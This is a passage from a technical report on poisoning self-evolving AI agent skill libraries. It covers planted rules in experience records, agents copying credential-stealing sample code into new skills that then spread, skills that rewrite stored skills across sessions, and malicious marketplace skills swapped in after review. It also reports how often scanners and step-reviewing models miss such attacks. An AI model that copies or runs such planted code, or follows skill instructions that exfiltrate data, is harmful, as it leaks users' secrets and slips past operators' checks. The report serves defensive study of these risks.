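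Zhang and colleagues' main experiment also suggests that the planted content matters. They adapted both earlier attacks to plant the same misleading rule as SkillPoison, using 15 records. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, PoisonedEvolution then succeeded 93.6 percent of the time and SkillJack 84.4 percent. SkillPoison's success rate was only two percentage points higher than PoisonedEvolution's. A system that had rejected PoisonedEvolution nine times out of nine in the earlier experiment readily accepted it in this one. The evolver probably detected the harmful actions in the first experiment but did not flag a poor rule of thumb in the second.

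The set-ups differ in so many ways that their success rates cannot settle which attack is the most dangerous:

| Study | Attacker's share in the main test | What counted as success | How far it followed the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 of 30 records | New text in the skill describes the planted behaviour | Stored |
| Ying and colleagues | 305 of 356 skills in the larger selection test | The selected skill looks harmful to an automated check | Selected |
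| Luo and colleagues | 20 of 40 records | The agent completes a later task and adds a harmless marker | Action performed |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 cases, strongest when they fill the batch | The agent applies the planted rule to a later task | Wrong answers or wasted steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 15 records | A correct answer becomes wrong in line with the planted rule | Wrong answers |

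An agent can use a poisoned skill without causing harm, so even a measure of use can be misleading. Alongside the attack success rate, Zhang and colleagues report an "adoption" rate, the share of tasks on which the skill visibly influenced the agent, whether or not the agent followed the planted rule. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, adoption was 98.6 percent with no attack. When they adapted Wang and colleagues' attack to the same setting, adoption was 98.1 percent, but the attack success rate was 6.2 percent.

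The evidence on stronger models is just as mixed. GPT-5.5 had some of the highest success rates in the query-only study and the lowest average in the SkillPoison study, while GPT-5.4 was the most resistant evolver in the SkillClaw trials. Operators therefore cannot assume that upgrading the model will make the problem better or worse.

None of these experiments reproduces the case that should most worry the operator of a pooled service, in which a few poisoned records sit among thousands, every optional check is switched on, the library is mostly clean, and a skill does real damage when an agent selects it. The existing results suggest that each step is possible under some conditions, but they do not give the probability of the whole sequence. An operator can estimate that probability better by sending harmless, clearly marked test records through their own pipeline and recording separately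 whether the marker is stored, selected and acted on.

Results from one round of evolution may also understate the risk. An agent that follows a poisoned skill leaves a new record of the same behaviour, and the evolver may count that record as further support from another user. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. If it happens, an attacker would need to supply only the first two or three records.

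## Copying from retrieved skills: spread and persistence

Agents such as Voyager read stored skills before they write a new one. If a stored skill is malicious, the agent may use it as a template and copy the harmful part into the new one. This can happen without poisoned experience records, and even if the agent never runs the attacker's skill.

Suppose the accounts agent installs a public skill that exports invoices but also sends the company's passwords to a stranger. If the agent runs the skill, the passwords leak until somebody deletes the skill. If the agent copies the leaking lines into a script for a single job, the passwords leak when that script runs. But if the agent saves those lines in a new skill for credit notes, deleting the invoice skill won't remove them from the library, and the agent may copy them again when it writes another skill.

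Wu and colleagues call this last outcome self-poisoning, and their EVOMAL experiments are the main evidence on it. The agent chooses the copy's name, so a blocklist of known bad skills misses it. The other detectors the team tried were also unreliable.

### Copying once, from documentation

A skill's documentation often includes sample code for the agent to adapt. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put harmful operations into such samples. They used a model to expand 81 malicious skills into 1,070, then tested each with eight combinations of coding agent and model. The user's request was always routine.

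The agents wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of trials, depending on the combination of agent and model, and ran it in 2.3 to 27.1 percent. The 11.6 percent comes from Codex with GPT-5.4, where 61 percent of runs failed for technical reasons and counted as unsuccessful attacks. Among its completed runs, the rate was about 30 percent. Excluding technical failures for all combinations gives a range of 13.5 to 76 percent, but the 76 percent comes from a combination that completed only about a third of its runs.

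Every trial began with the malicious skill already in the agent's context, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never retrieve it. With Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct commands to do something harmful never worked, while the sample code led to harmful actions in 25 of 1,070 trials. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful command may still imitate harmful sample code.

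This weakness is older than skill libraries. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that a single poisoned example in a searchable code collection could introduce vulnerabilities into about 48 percent of the code written by CodeLlama, an older model.

In these studies, the agent did not save the copied code as a skill, so no later task could retrieve it. But the effects can outlast the task. In one of Qu and colleagues' demonstrations, Codex created settings files that redirected later package installations to an attacker's registry, and the files remained after the session ended.

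### Copying into the library

Wu and colleagues tested a coding agent that does save its copies. They gave it a library like Voyager's, with 232 harmless skills and 8 planted ones. They drew the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems reported on GitHub, keeping 153 that involved programming tools. For each task, the agent saw the five skills that matched best, wrote a reusable tool and saved it.

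The planted skills contained harmful code along with material that encouraged an agent to reproduce it. The experiments ran in isolation with fake passwords, so nothing real could leak.

All six models added new harmful skills to the library. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 20.3 percent of tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 41.8 percent. The 8 planted skills led to between 31 and 64 new ones, depending on the model. Nearly all the copies ran their harmful code during the task that produced them.

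When Wu and colleagues removed the encouragement to copy from the planted skills and left only the harmful code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied it on 17 of 153 tasks (11.1 percent). In a control without harmful code, the same model copied harmless helper code on 21 tasks (13.7 percent). The four-task difference could easily be chance, so the model may have been copying whatever it saw without noticing what the code did. Wu and colleagues ran the test without encouragement only on this model. Four of the other five models copied harmless code on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so most of them would probably copy harmful code less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did without encouragement.

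DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate also changed with the library and the tasks:

| Condition | Tasks that added a harmful skill |
|---|---|
| Main test | 41.8% |
| 1 planted skill instead of 8 | 19.6% |
| 3 retrieved skills instead of 5 | 30.7% |
| 64 harmless skills instead of 232 | 60.1% |
| All 500 tasks instead of the selected 153 | 25.8% |
| Harmful code without encouragement to copy | 11.1% |

The figure for a single planted skill is the most worrying for an operator, because missing one skill when reviewing a library could be enough. The effect of library size is more reassuring, since harmless skills compete with planted ones for the same five places. A large library protects less if the attacker writes descriptions for a particular kind of work. When Wu and colleagues did this for three kinds of task, the models' overall rates rose to between 35.3 and 63.5 percent.

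The highest rate for any one kind of task, 86.7 percent, is 13 of 15 tasks, and the same model copied harmless code on 7 of those 15. The reported gains from targeting are also uncertain. They come from comparing 85 targeted tasks with the full set of 153, so some of the increase may reflect which tasks the researchers chose.

Two features of the experiment probably raised all these rates. The researchers told the agent to write a tool for every task, whereas an ordinary agent often finishes a job without saving anything. The agent could also read retrieved skills but not call them, so it had to write its own version of any skill it wanted to use. An agent without these restrictions might copy less, but it might also run the planted skill directly.

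Wu and colleagues found similar rates when DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked inside OpenHands and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents. The copying is therefore not specific to one agent program, but these runs used the same preselected skills and tasks.

The six models did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The closest evidence on those is from Sun and colleagues, who included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in their tests of copied security flaws. Both models copied flaws, but they might still refuse to copy malware, because code that steals passwords is easier to notice than an accidental flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw at the end of only 11.8 percent of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

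### Retrieval multiplied by copying

An agent can copy a planted skill only after retrieving it. The share of tasks that add a harmful skill is therefore a product. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro,

$$P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved}) = 0.784 \times 0.533 = 0.418.$$

The search returned at least one planted skill for 120 of the 153 tasks. In 64 of those 120, the model copied from a planted skill.

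The search did not depend on the model, so the 78.4 percent was the same for all six. The models differed only in how often they copied what the search returned, from about 26 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 53.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Model size did not explain the order. Devstral, with 22 billion parameters, copied nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 1.6 trillion.

The models' ranking also changed with the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall rate fell to 24.6 percent and MiniMax-M2.7's rose from 20.3 to 30.7 percent. An operator therefore can't use the ranking to choose a safe model.

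The same calculation explains why the rate fell on the 347 tasks that the researchers had first left out. Retrieval dropped from 78.4 to 61.7 percent, but copying dropped further, from 53.3 to 30.4 percent. The search often returned planted skills that had little to do with the task, and the model was then less likely to use them as a template. The match between skill and task also mattered in the main test, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro added a harmful skill on 84 percent of tasks from pytest, a testing tool, 16 percent of those from the web framework Django, and none from SymPy, which does symbolic mathematics.

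### When copies produce more copies

Once the agent has saved a harmful copy, a later task can retrieve it and produce another. Wu and colleagues describe this with a branching process, a model that epidemiologists use to work out whether an infection will spread or die out. The expected number of new harmful skills that each existing one produces per round is

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the agent copies the skill when it retrieves it, $q$ is the average number of times the agent retrieves the skill per round, and $\phi$ is the chance that a new copy survives into the next round's library.

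In an invented example, an agent copies a harmful skill 60 percent of the time, retrieves it for three tasks per round, and keeps half of the skills it writes. Then $\rho = 0.6 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and the infection tends to die out. If the agent retrieves the skill for four tasks, $\rho = 0.6 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 1.2$, and the infection tends to grow. Starting from eight harmful skills, the expected number after ten rounds is $8 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 3, in the first case and $8 \times 1.2^{10}$, or about 50, in the second.

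When a library holds only a few harmful skills, they can die out by chance even if each produces more than one copy on average. Suppose the number of copies each skill produces follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with mean $\rho = 1.2$. The descendants of a single harmful skill would then die out about 69 percent of the time, but the descendants of eight would all die out only about 5 percent of the time. One bad skill disappearing by itself therefore does not show that the library is resistant.

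Defences can target individual terms in the formula. A warning in the agent's system prompt can lower $c$, and a quarantine that keeps new skills out of searches brings $q$ to zero.

The model treats $c$, $q$ and $\phi$ as constant. In a real library, this can hold only at the start, because harmful copies soon compete with one another for the few places in each search result.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a related model for attacks that spread from one agent to another, and reports much larger reproduction numbers, between 21 and 32. These count new infections over the whole time an agent stays infected, not per round. They also depend heavily on how quickly somebody cleans up. If each agent contacts $k$ others per cycle, an attack succeeds with probability $a$, and an infected agent recovers with probability $\gamma$ per cycle, then

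$$R_0 = \frac{\ln(1 + k a)}{-\ln(1 - \gamma)}.$$

The published range assumes $k = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. If half of the infected agents recovered in each cycle, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4. This is still above 1, so the infection would spread, but much more slowly.

### After the planted skills are gone

To test whether copies could sustain an infection by themselves, Wu and colleagues simulated a library over several rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and the simulation then replaced a random half of the library, excluding the planted skills, with skills the agent had just written. The planted skills stayed throughout one version of the simulation, while in the other the researchers removed them after the first round and ran five more rounds.

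The table shows the version without them. Growth of 1 means no change from one round to the next.

| Model | Copy rate in the first round | Growth per round from the formula | Observed growth per round | Final infection rate relative to the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44% | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 times |
| Gemma 4 | 32% | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 times |
| Devstral | 52% | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 times |
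| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 31% | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45% | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 times |

By the last round, Qwen3-Coder-Next was adding harmful skills on 68 percent of tasks, about twice its starting rate. The rate was almost the same, 66.7 percent, when the planted skills stayed in the library, so by then their presence made little difference. Gemma 4's rate rose slightly and Devstral's stayed about level. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had copied most often in the main test, fell to almost zero.

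The difference lay in retrieval. Over the five rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 worked on 765 tasks each, and the search never returned a harmful copy that the model itself had written. For each of the other four models, it returned such copies between 287 and 741 times. Wu and colleagues observe that Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose helpers, which kept matching unrelated tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote skills for narrow purposes.

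The formula had predicted rapid growth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with $0.450 \times 12.30 \times 0.995 = 5.51$ new copies per harmful skill in each round. The error came from the second factor, which the researchers estimated by adding each harmful copy to the original library by itself. A copy matched about 12 tasks on average there, but none in the changing library, where it competed with everything else the agent had written.

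They suspect that the model's own harmless skills crowded out the harmful ones, but did not test this directly. This explanation is not fully satisfying, because the same 153 tasks came back every round, and a skill written for one task should match that task well when it returns.

With the planted skills still in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate rose to about 53 percent, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulating copies. It is unclear how copies could have driven this increase if searches never returned the model's copies in the other version. The planted skills may instead have faced less competition as the agent's narrow skills replaced the general ones.

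The formula failed for other models too. It predicted growth (a value above 1) for all six, but the infection clearly grew in only two. Part of the gap between predicted and observed growth arises because the formula counts copies per skill, which can multiply quickly, while the observed figure tracks the share of tasks affected, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Qwen3-Coder-Next started at 34.6 percent, so its observed growth could not have averaged more than a factor of 1.24 per round. This difference in measures doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection collapsed. The formula helps identify what an infection needs to spread, but it is not yet useful for predicting whether one will spread.

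In the model, agents are as likely to copy their own harmful skills as the attacker's, which may understate the danger. Three of the four language models that retrieved their own copies reproduced them more often than the attacker's originals. Qwen3-Coder-Next copied its own in 63 percent of cases and the attacker's in 44 percent.

The infection also spread faster when more of the library was replaced each round. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing a quarter of the library each round left the infection near its starting level, while replacing three quarters raised it to 60.1 percent, and it was still rising when the test ended. The planted skills appear to have stayed in the library during these runs, so the results don't show that the infection can survive without the attacker.

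Real libraries are unlikely to change exactly like this. The simulation discarded skills at random and added new ones without testing them, whereas SkillClaw, for example, can compare a revised skill with its predecessor. Testing whether skills are useful would remove some copies that worked badly, so the infection might spread more slowly.

Errors can fill an agent's store even without harmful code. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly wrote new records based on those it had read, until 99 percent of the store was false. After the starting point, the agent itself wrote every false record in good faith, so a detector that looks for text planted by an outsider would have found nothing.

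Deleting the original skill is not enough, just as with poisoned experience records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes the target of repair as "a derivation relation, not one storage location". In the accounts example, the repair involves tracing the credit-note skill back to the invoice skill, although the two have different names and authors.

### Copying between public skills

Public skills contain a lot of copied material. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 of them and found that 66.8 percent had at least one close match. In 95.3 percent of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6 percent of the skills were exact duplicates, so searching for a bad skill's hash would miss most of the related versions.

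Related skills often lacked the risky part, however. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing code patterns associated with security problems, such as passwords written directly into the code. Only 16 percent of the 16,587 links from these to similar skills led to one with the same pattern. They also found 22 skills that installed a known password stealer. Many legitimate skills closely resembled these 22, but only three links connected one malicious skill to another.

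Most skills similar to a malicious one can be clean even if malware is easy to copy, because an attacker may have added the malware to a popular skill whose other copies come from the clean original. A match between two skills also doesn't show which came first, or whether either author copied the other. Investigators can use matches to find skills to check, but they have to inspect the contents to tell which ones are harmful.

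The mistaken react-codeshift instruction is a clearer case of copying, and it spread without an attacker. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, found a public skill called wake-up that was meant to spread and contained instructions for the agent to distribute it. Wake-up relies on the agent following those instructions, whereas EVOMAL's harmful code spreads when an agent imitates it.

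## Delayed harm: backdoors and changes after review

In the EVOMAL experiments, nearly all the harmful copies ran during the task that produced them, so someone watching that task could have seen the damage. A skill can also be harmless when a reviewer checks it and cause damage weeks later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the check covers only the moment it was made and the system uses the skill later.

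What a skill does depends on its own files $s$, on any outside content $u$ that it tells the agent to fetch, and on the circumstances $z$ of the run, such as the task and the machine. Any of these can change after a review, so harm can arrive later in four ways:

- a publisher who has earned trust releases a harmful version, which changes $s$
- outside content that the skill relies on changes, which alters $u$ but not $s$
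- the skill rewrites itself or another stored skill, which changes $s$ without any release
- a condition wakes a backdoor, although only $z$ has changed

Comparing hashes before each use detects a change in $s$. It does not detect a change to a page the skill links to, or a backdoor that has just activated, because the skill still matches its hash in both cases.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is free compression software that most Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid. A contributor using the name Jia Tan won his trust, became a maintainer and then hid a backdoor in the software. The programmer Russ Cox compiled the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

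| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names, probably invented, complain of slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer" |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan can by now change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
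| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor's files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 5 March 2024 | The Linux distribution Debian moves 5.6.0 into its testing branch |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1; Andres Freund privately reports the backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund makes it public |

Jia Tan took 427 days to get direct access to the code and added the backdoor 420 days later. Most of the work in between was legitimate. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one on Tukaani, the project's website, and approved nearly all of them, apart from ordinary mistakes. He dates the first change that prepared the backdoor to January 2024, so even a very careful reviewer would have had good reason to trust Jia Tan until then.

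Reading the public source code in February would not have been enough either. The repository contained the backdoor's files, disguised as test data, but Tukaani states that it never contained the code to activate them. Jia Tan put that code only into the packaged releases, and signed them. The backdoor stayed idle until the attacker sent a hidden command at the start of a remote login. XZ therefore combined a publisher who turned malicious with a backdoor that needed a trigger.

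Freund (2024), who described himself as "not a security researcher", noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version of liblzma and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. At first he suspected that only Debian's own package was compromised.

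Valgrind had already reported errors on Red Hat's systems on 4 March. Jia Tan was probably able to settle the matter more easily than a stranger could have. He responded with a fix that misrepresented the cause, then altered the backdoor itself to stop the errors.

The backdoor came close to wide release. When Freund went public, the compromised versions were in Fedora's development branch, the Fedora 40 beta and Debian's pre-release branches, but in few finished systems. TechTarget lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise, Amazon Linux and Ubuntu among the unaffected systems. Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu came on the same day that Freund reported the backdoor.

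Besides luck, a change to another component, systemd, might have limited the attack. The backdoor reached the login service through systemd, and the change, which systemd's developers had merged on 5 March, would apparently have cut that connection. Without Freund's discovery, the attack would probably have reached some finished systems, but perhaps not later ones built with the new systemd.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

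An attacker on a skill marketplace can copy somebody else's useful work instead of spending years producing their own. On 2 July 2026, an attacker cloned the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, and used an organisation name nearly identical to the original. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that by 5 July the cloned skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the company Vercel, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skills were still faithful copies, so a reviewer who read them that day would have found nothing wrong.

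On 11 July the attacker added set-up instructions that led agents to run password-stealing software. The skills kept their names and accumulated installs, and they were on the registry's trending list the same day. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity but 22 days after the attacker changed them. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that far fewer people were watching the skills.

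News coverage, including TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, put the total at 1.7 million downloads. That figure is the sum of the registry's install counters for the whole family of skills. Zenity stresses that it is not a count of people, because one person can install several skills or install the same one repeatedly.

The sum overstates the reach, because most users probably installed all six skills at once. On 11 July the counter for the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six counters together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual counters stood near 300,000, about a sixth of the 1.7 million total. The number of separate installations would therefore be nearer to 300,000.

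The number of victims is unknown and could be much smaller still, because installing a skill only copied its files. The theft happened if an agent followed the set-up instructions or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. Users who installed a skill before 11 July would have kept a clean copy unless they later updated it and received the malicious one. TechRadar notes that anyone with a malicious copy still has to delete it by hand.

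### When only the linked page changes

In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated an attack that did not require changing the skill's own files. It wrote a skill that built web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and told the agent to follow set-up documentation at a web address AIR owned. The address at first led to the genuine documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, and that a marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted it after a few days.

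AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram. Once enough people had installed it, the company replaced the linked page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent only the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have used everything the agent had access to.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and AIR had a reason to want a large number, since it was launching a marketplace of vetted skills. The Hacker News still considers the method sound, because the scanners check only the files they receive.

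Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced other parts of the account through public records on GitHub and found the submission, its review and the skill file, which was still online three months later. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file. Only the address was wrong, and an honest author could have written the same instructions for a new piece of software. A reviewer who did not know where Google hosts Stitch had little chance of noticing the error.

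Most figures on how many skills are exposed to this also come from AIR. The company counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, adds in *Partnering with Air* that 925 live skills relied on dead links. AIR registered those links and by its own count gained control of about 134,000 agents. Even a skill written by an honest author can be exposed this way if the registration lapses on an address it links to.

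Another company, Manifold Security, found a similar problem with placeholder domains, the stand-in web addresses used in examples. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that some of these addresses had begun redirecting visitors to scam sites. The redirects used cloaking, which shows different pages to different visitors, and Manifold observed them on Macs. A reviewer who opened the same link on another type of computer might therefore have seen nothing unusual.

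### SkillHarm: skills that rewrite stored skills

A skill can make the change itself, without anyone releasing a new version or editing a web page. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this alongside ordinary malicious skills. Its benchmark has 879 attacks built from 71 skills and covers 12 kinds of harm, including data theft, falsified results and deleted evidence. The attacker publishes the skill and has no access to the user's machine afterwards.

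In the 687 fixed cases, the skill contains the harmful content from the start and causes harm during the task. In the 192 self-altering cases, the agent carries out two tasks. During the first, the skill silently rewrites part of the stored skill package but does no other harm. The researchers then copy only the altered package into a fresh environment for the second task, during which the harm is supposed to occur.

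A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the attacks. For the fixed cases, it could place harmful content only in or behind files that agents had opened in at least 30 percent of normal runs. After each run, a small program checked whether the specific harm had occurred, such as private data reaching an outside address. This is more reliable than asking a model to judge. Another agent discarded about 30 percent of the attacks because they were impossible or badly measured. A person checked 40 of its decisions and agreed with 35.

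The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often the agent explicitly refused to follow the suspicious content:

| Agent and model | Fixed: success | Fixed: refusal | Self-altering: success | Self-altering: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 0.6% | 45.8% | 0.5% |
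| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 5.8% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 25.3% | 51.6% | 2.1% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 37.8% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

The models that were fairly good at refusing fixed attacks mostly lost that ability when the attack was spread over two sessions. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the sessions. The first task gives the agent little to object to, and by the second task the harmful content is part of a skill it already uses.

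Attacks on Opus 4.7 in Claude Code succeeded in only 9.4 percent of runs, and much of that resistance came from the agent not using the poisoned file. When it did use the file, the attack succeeded 41.5 percent of the time. If attacks can succeed only through that file, the agent must have used it in about 23 percent of runs ($9.4 / 41.5$). In OpenCode, attacks on the same model succeeded in 39.5 percent of runs overall and 53.2 percent of those where it used the file, which implies that it did so in about 74 percent of runs. Ning and colleagues credit Claude Code with better security, but their figures don't show whether it protected the model by design or simply led it to use the file less often. In the second case, a change that made the agent better at using skills would also make it easier to attack.

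Users would often have had no reason to suspect an attack, because their own task also succeeded. Averaged over six of the agents, this happened in 48.1 percent of the successful fixed attacks and 37.9 percent of the successful self-altering ones.

None of the defences the team tried was dependable. Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 55.6 percent of the fixed attacks and 68.8 percent of the self-altering ones when it used Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.5, it flagged 21.5 and 5.2 percent. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged less than 10 percent of each type. The agent that wrote the attacks could test its drafts against a separate detector, so these samples were probably harder to catch than typical malware.

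Even with a warning in the system prompt, attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against nearly all the agents. This figure is not comparable with the no-warning results in the table, because the team tested the warning only against the attacks that had worked best. The warning did help in some configurations.

In a sample of 200 runs, the team also had a model review each step before the agent took it. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4 percent of the successful fixed attacks and 12 percent of the successful self-altering ones, but it also blocked 42 and 40 percent, respectively, of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs (26 and 14 percent) but missed more of the attacks (36 and 44 percent). The blocking rates may overstate how often the models blocked harmless runs, because a run in which the attack failed can still contain a harmful attempt that the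 model was right to stop.

The self-altering results come from only 12 pairs of tasks, 6 skills and one method of rewriting. The researchers also chose pairs in which the second task could reuse the altered skill and do serious damage. The rates therefore show how agents behave once that situation arises, not how often it would arise in an ordinary library.

### Why a test in one session misses the change

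A typical safety test gives an agent a clean copy of its library, runs one task, inspects the result and discards everything. If $L_n$ is the library before session $n$ and $x_n$ is the task, the session really has two outputs:

$$(\text{result}_n, L_{n+1}) = \text{run}(L_n, x_n).$$

The test checks $\text{result}_0$ and discards $L_1$, where a self-altering skill leaves its harmful content. Repeating the test would not help, because each run starts again from $L_0$. The tester has to keep $L_1$, compare it with $L_0$ and use it for further tasks.

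When a task should leave the library unchanged, any change is suspicious. But a self-evolving agent changes its library all the time, so the tester has to determine whether each change came from the normal skill-writing process.

Backdoors are hard to find even with many test sessions. If a backdoor's trigger condition holds in a fraction $p$ of tasks, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen test tasks all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, or about 60 percent for $p = 0.01$ and $n = 50$. An attacker also has a strong incentive to choose a condition that tests will never meet. The event-stream malware, for example, acted only against users of one bitcoin wallet. A planted rule learned from ordinary queries can be just as selective. Changes to outside content are even harder to test for, because the harmful page may not exist yet during testing.

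### When a record of success replaces a reputation

XZ's users relied on Collin's judgment of Jia Tan. A self-evolving library may have no human contributor to judge, but a skill can still gain trust by working well, if the agent comes to prefer it or the operator stops checking it. Jia Tan's record was also good, but version 5.6.0 contained a backdoor.

A record of harmless use is some evidence that a skill is safe. After $n$ uses without harm, an operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harm is below roughly $3/n$, so 300 clean uses suggest a rate under 1 percent. The calculation assumes that later uses resemble the earlier ones, that the skill and its linked content stay the same, and that someone would have noticed any harm. Delayed attacks break at least one of these assumptions, so a clean record is much better evidence against accidental faults than against deliberate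 attacks.

A skill can also gain a track record much faster than a person can. Jia Tan worked on the project for 847 days before adding the backdoor, while a busy agent could use a skill 300 times in a week.

A self-written skill is safer than XZ was in one respect, because it has no publisher who could turn malicious. An attacker may still steal the library's credentials or poison its records. The other three kinds of delayed harm apply to self-written skills much as they do to published ones.

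Linux distributions accepted version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils largely because earlier versions had been sound. Operators of a skill library make the same mistake if they let a revised skill keep the previous version's score. They can avoid this by tying each score to one exact version and resetting it after every change, but that does not help if the only change is to a page the skill links to.

A backdoor would probably be harder to discover in a skill library than it was in XZ. Freund could spot a half-second delay because logins normally take about the same time. An agent's tasks vary far more in duration, so a similar delay would go unnoticed. Distributions also try new software in pre-release versions first, so Freund could find the backdoor before most users had it. SkillClaw's operator could similarly give each new version to a few users for several weeks, instead of sending it to everyone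 the next morning, and assign somebody to investigate anything odd.

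## What scanners find in public skill registries, and what they miss

No public marketplace could try each of tens of thousands of uploaded skills on a few users for several weeks. Marketplaces and security companies mostly use scanners instead, which are programs that automatically examine a skill and flag anything suspicious. Most published estimates of how many public skills are dangerous also come from scanners. These estimates range from about 1 in 600 to more than 1 in 4.

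### Weakness and malice

The highest and lowest estimates come from two studies with the same first author, Yi Liu. Both covered the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com, about a month apart. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025. It excluded duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and skills whose source had disappeared, and found at least one weakness in 26.1 percent of the remaining 31,132.

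Nearly half of the skills flagged for a weakness (12.8 of the 26.1 percentage points) had only minor problems, such as installing a package without specifying a version. Another 8.1 points could have been either careless or hostile. The remaining 5.2 points had features that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice, such as code that collects passwords. That label is too strong for many of them, since the researchers found clear signs of malice in only 23 of the 87 riskiest skills when they examined them by hand.

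In the second study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and looked only for harmful behaviour that they could observe. They used a set of rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each one in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something that called for a closer look. Two researchers independently reviewed them and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with a good reason to access sensitive data, such as password managers.

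The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The team re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills it had not confirmed, and judged 1.9 percent of them to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. The same share of all 4,130 would add about 78. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that did not fire within the test's limit of 60 seconds per run. These triggers may be harmless, but if a tenth of the skills containing them were malicious, and the same proportions held across all 4,130, the total would more than triple.

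### The ClawHub campaign

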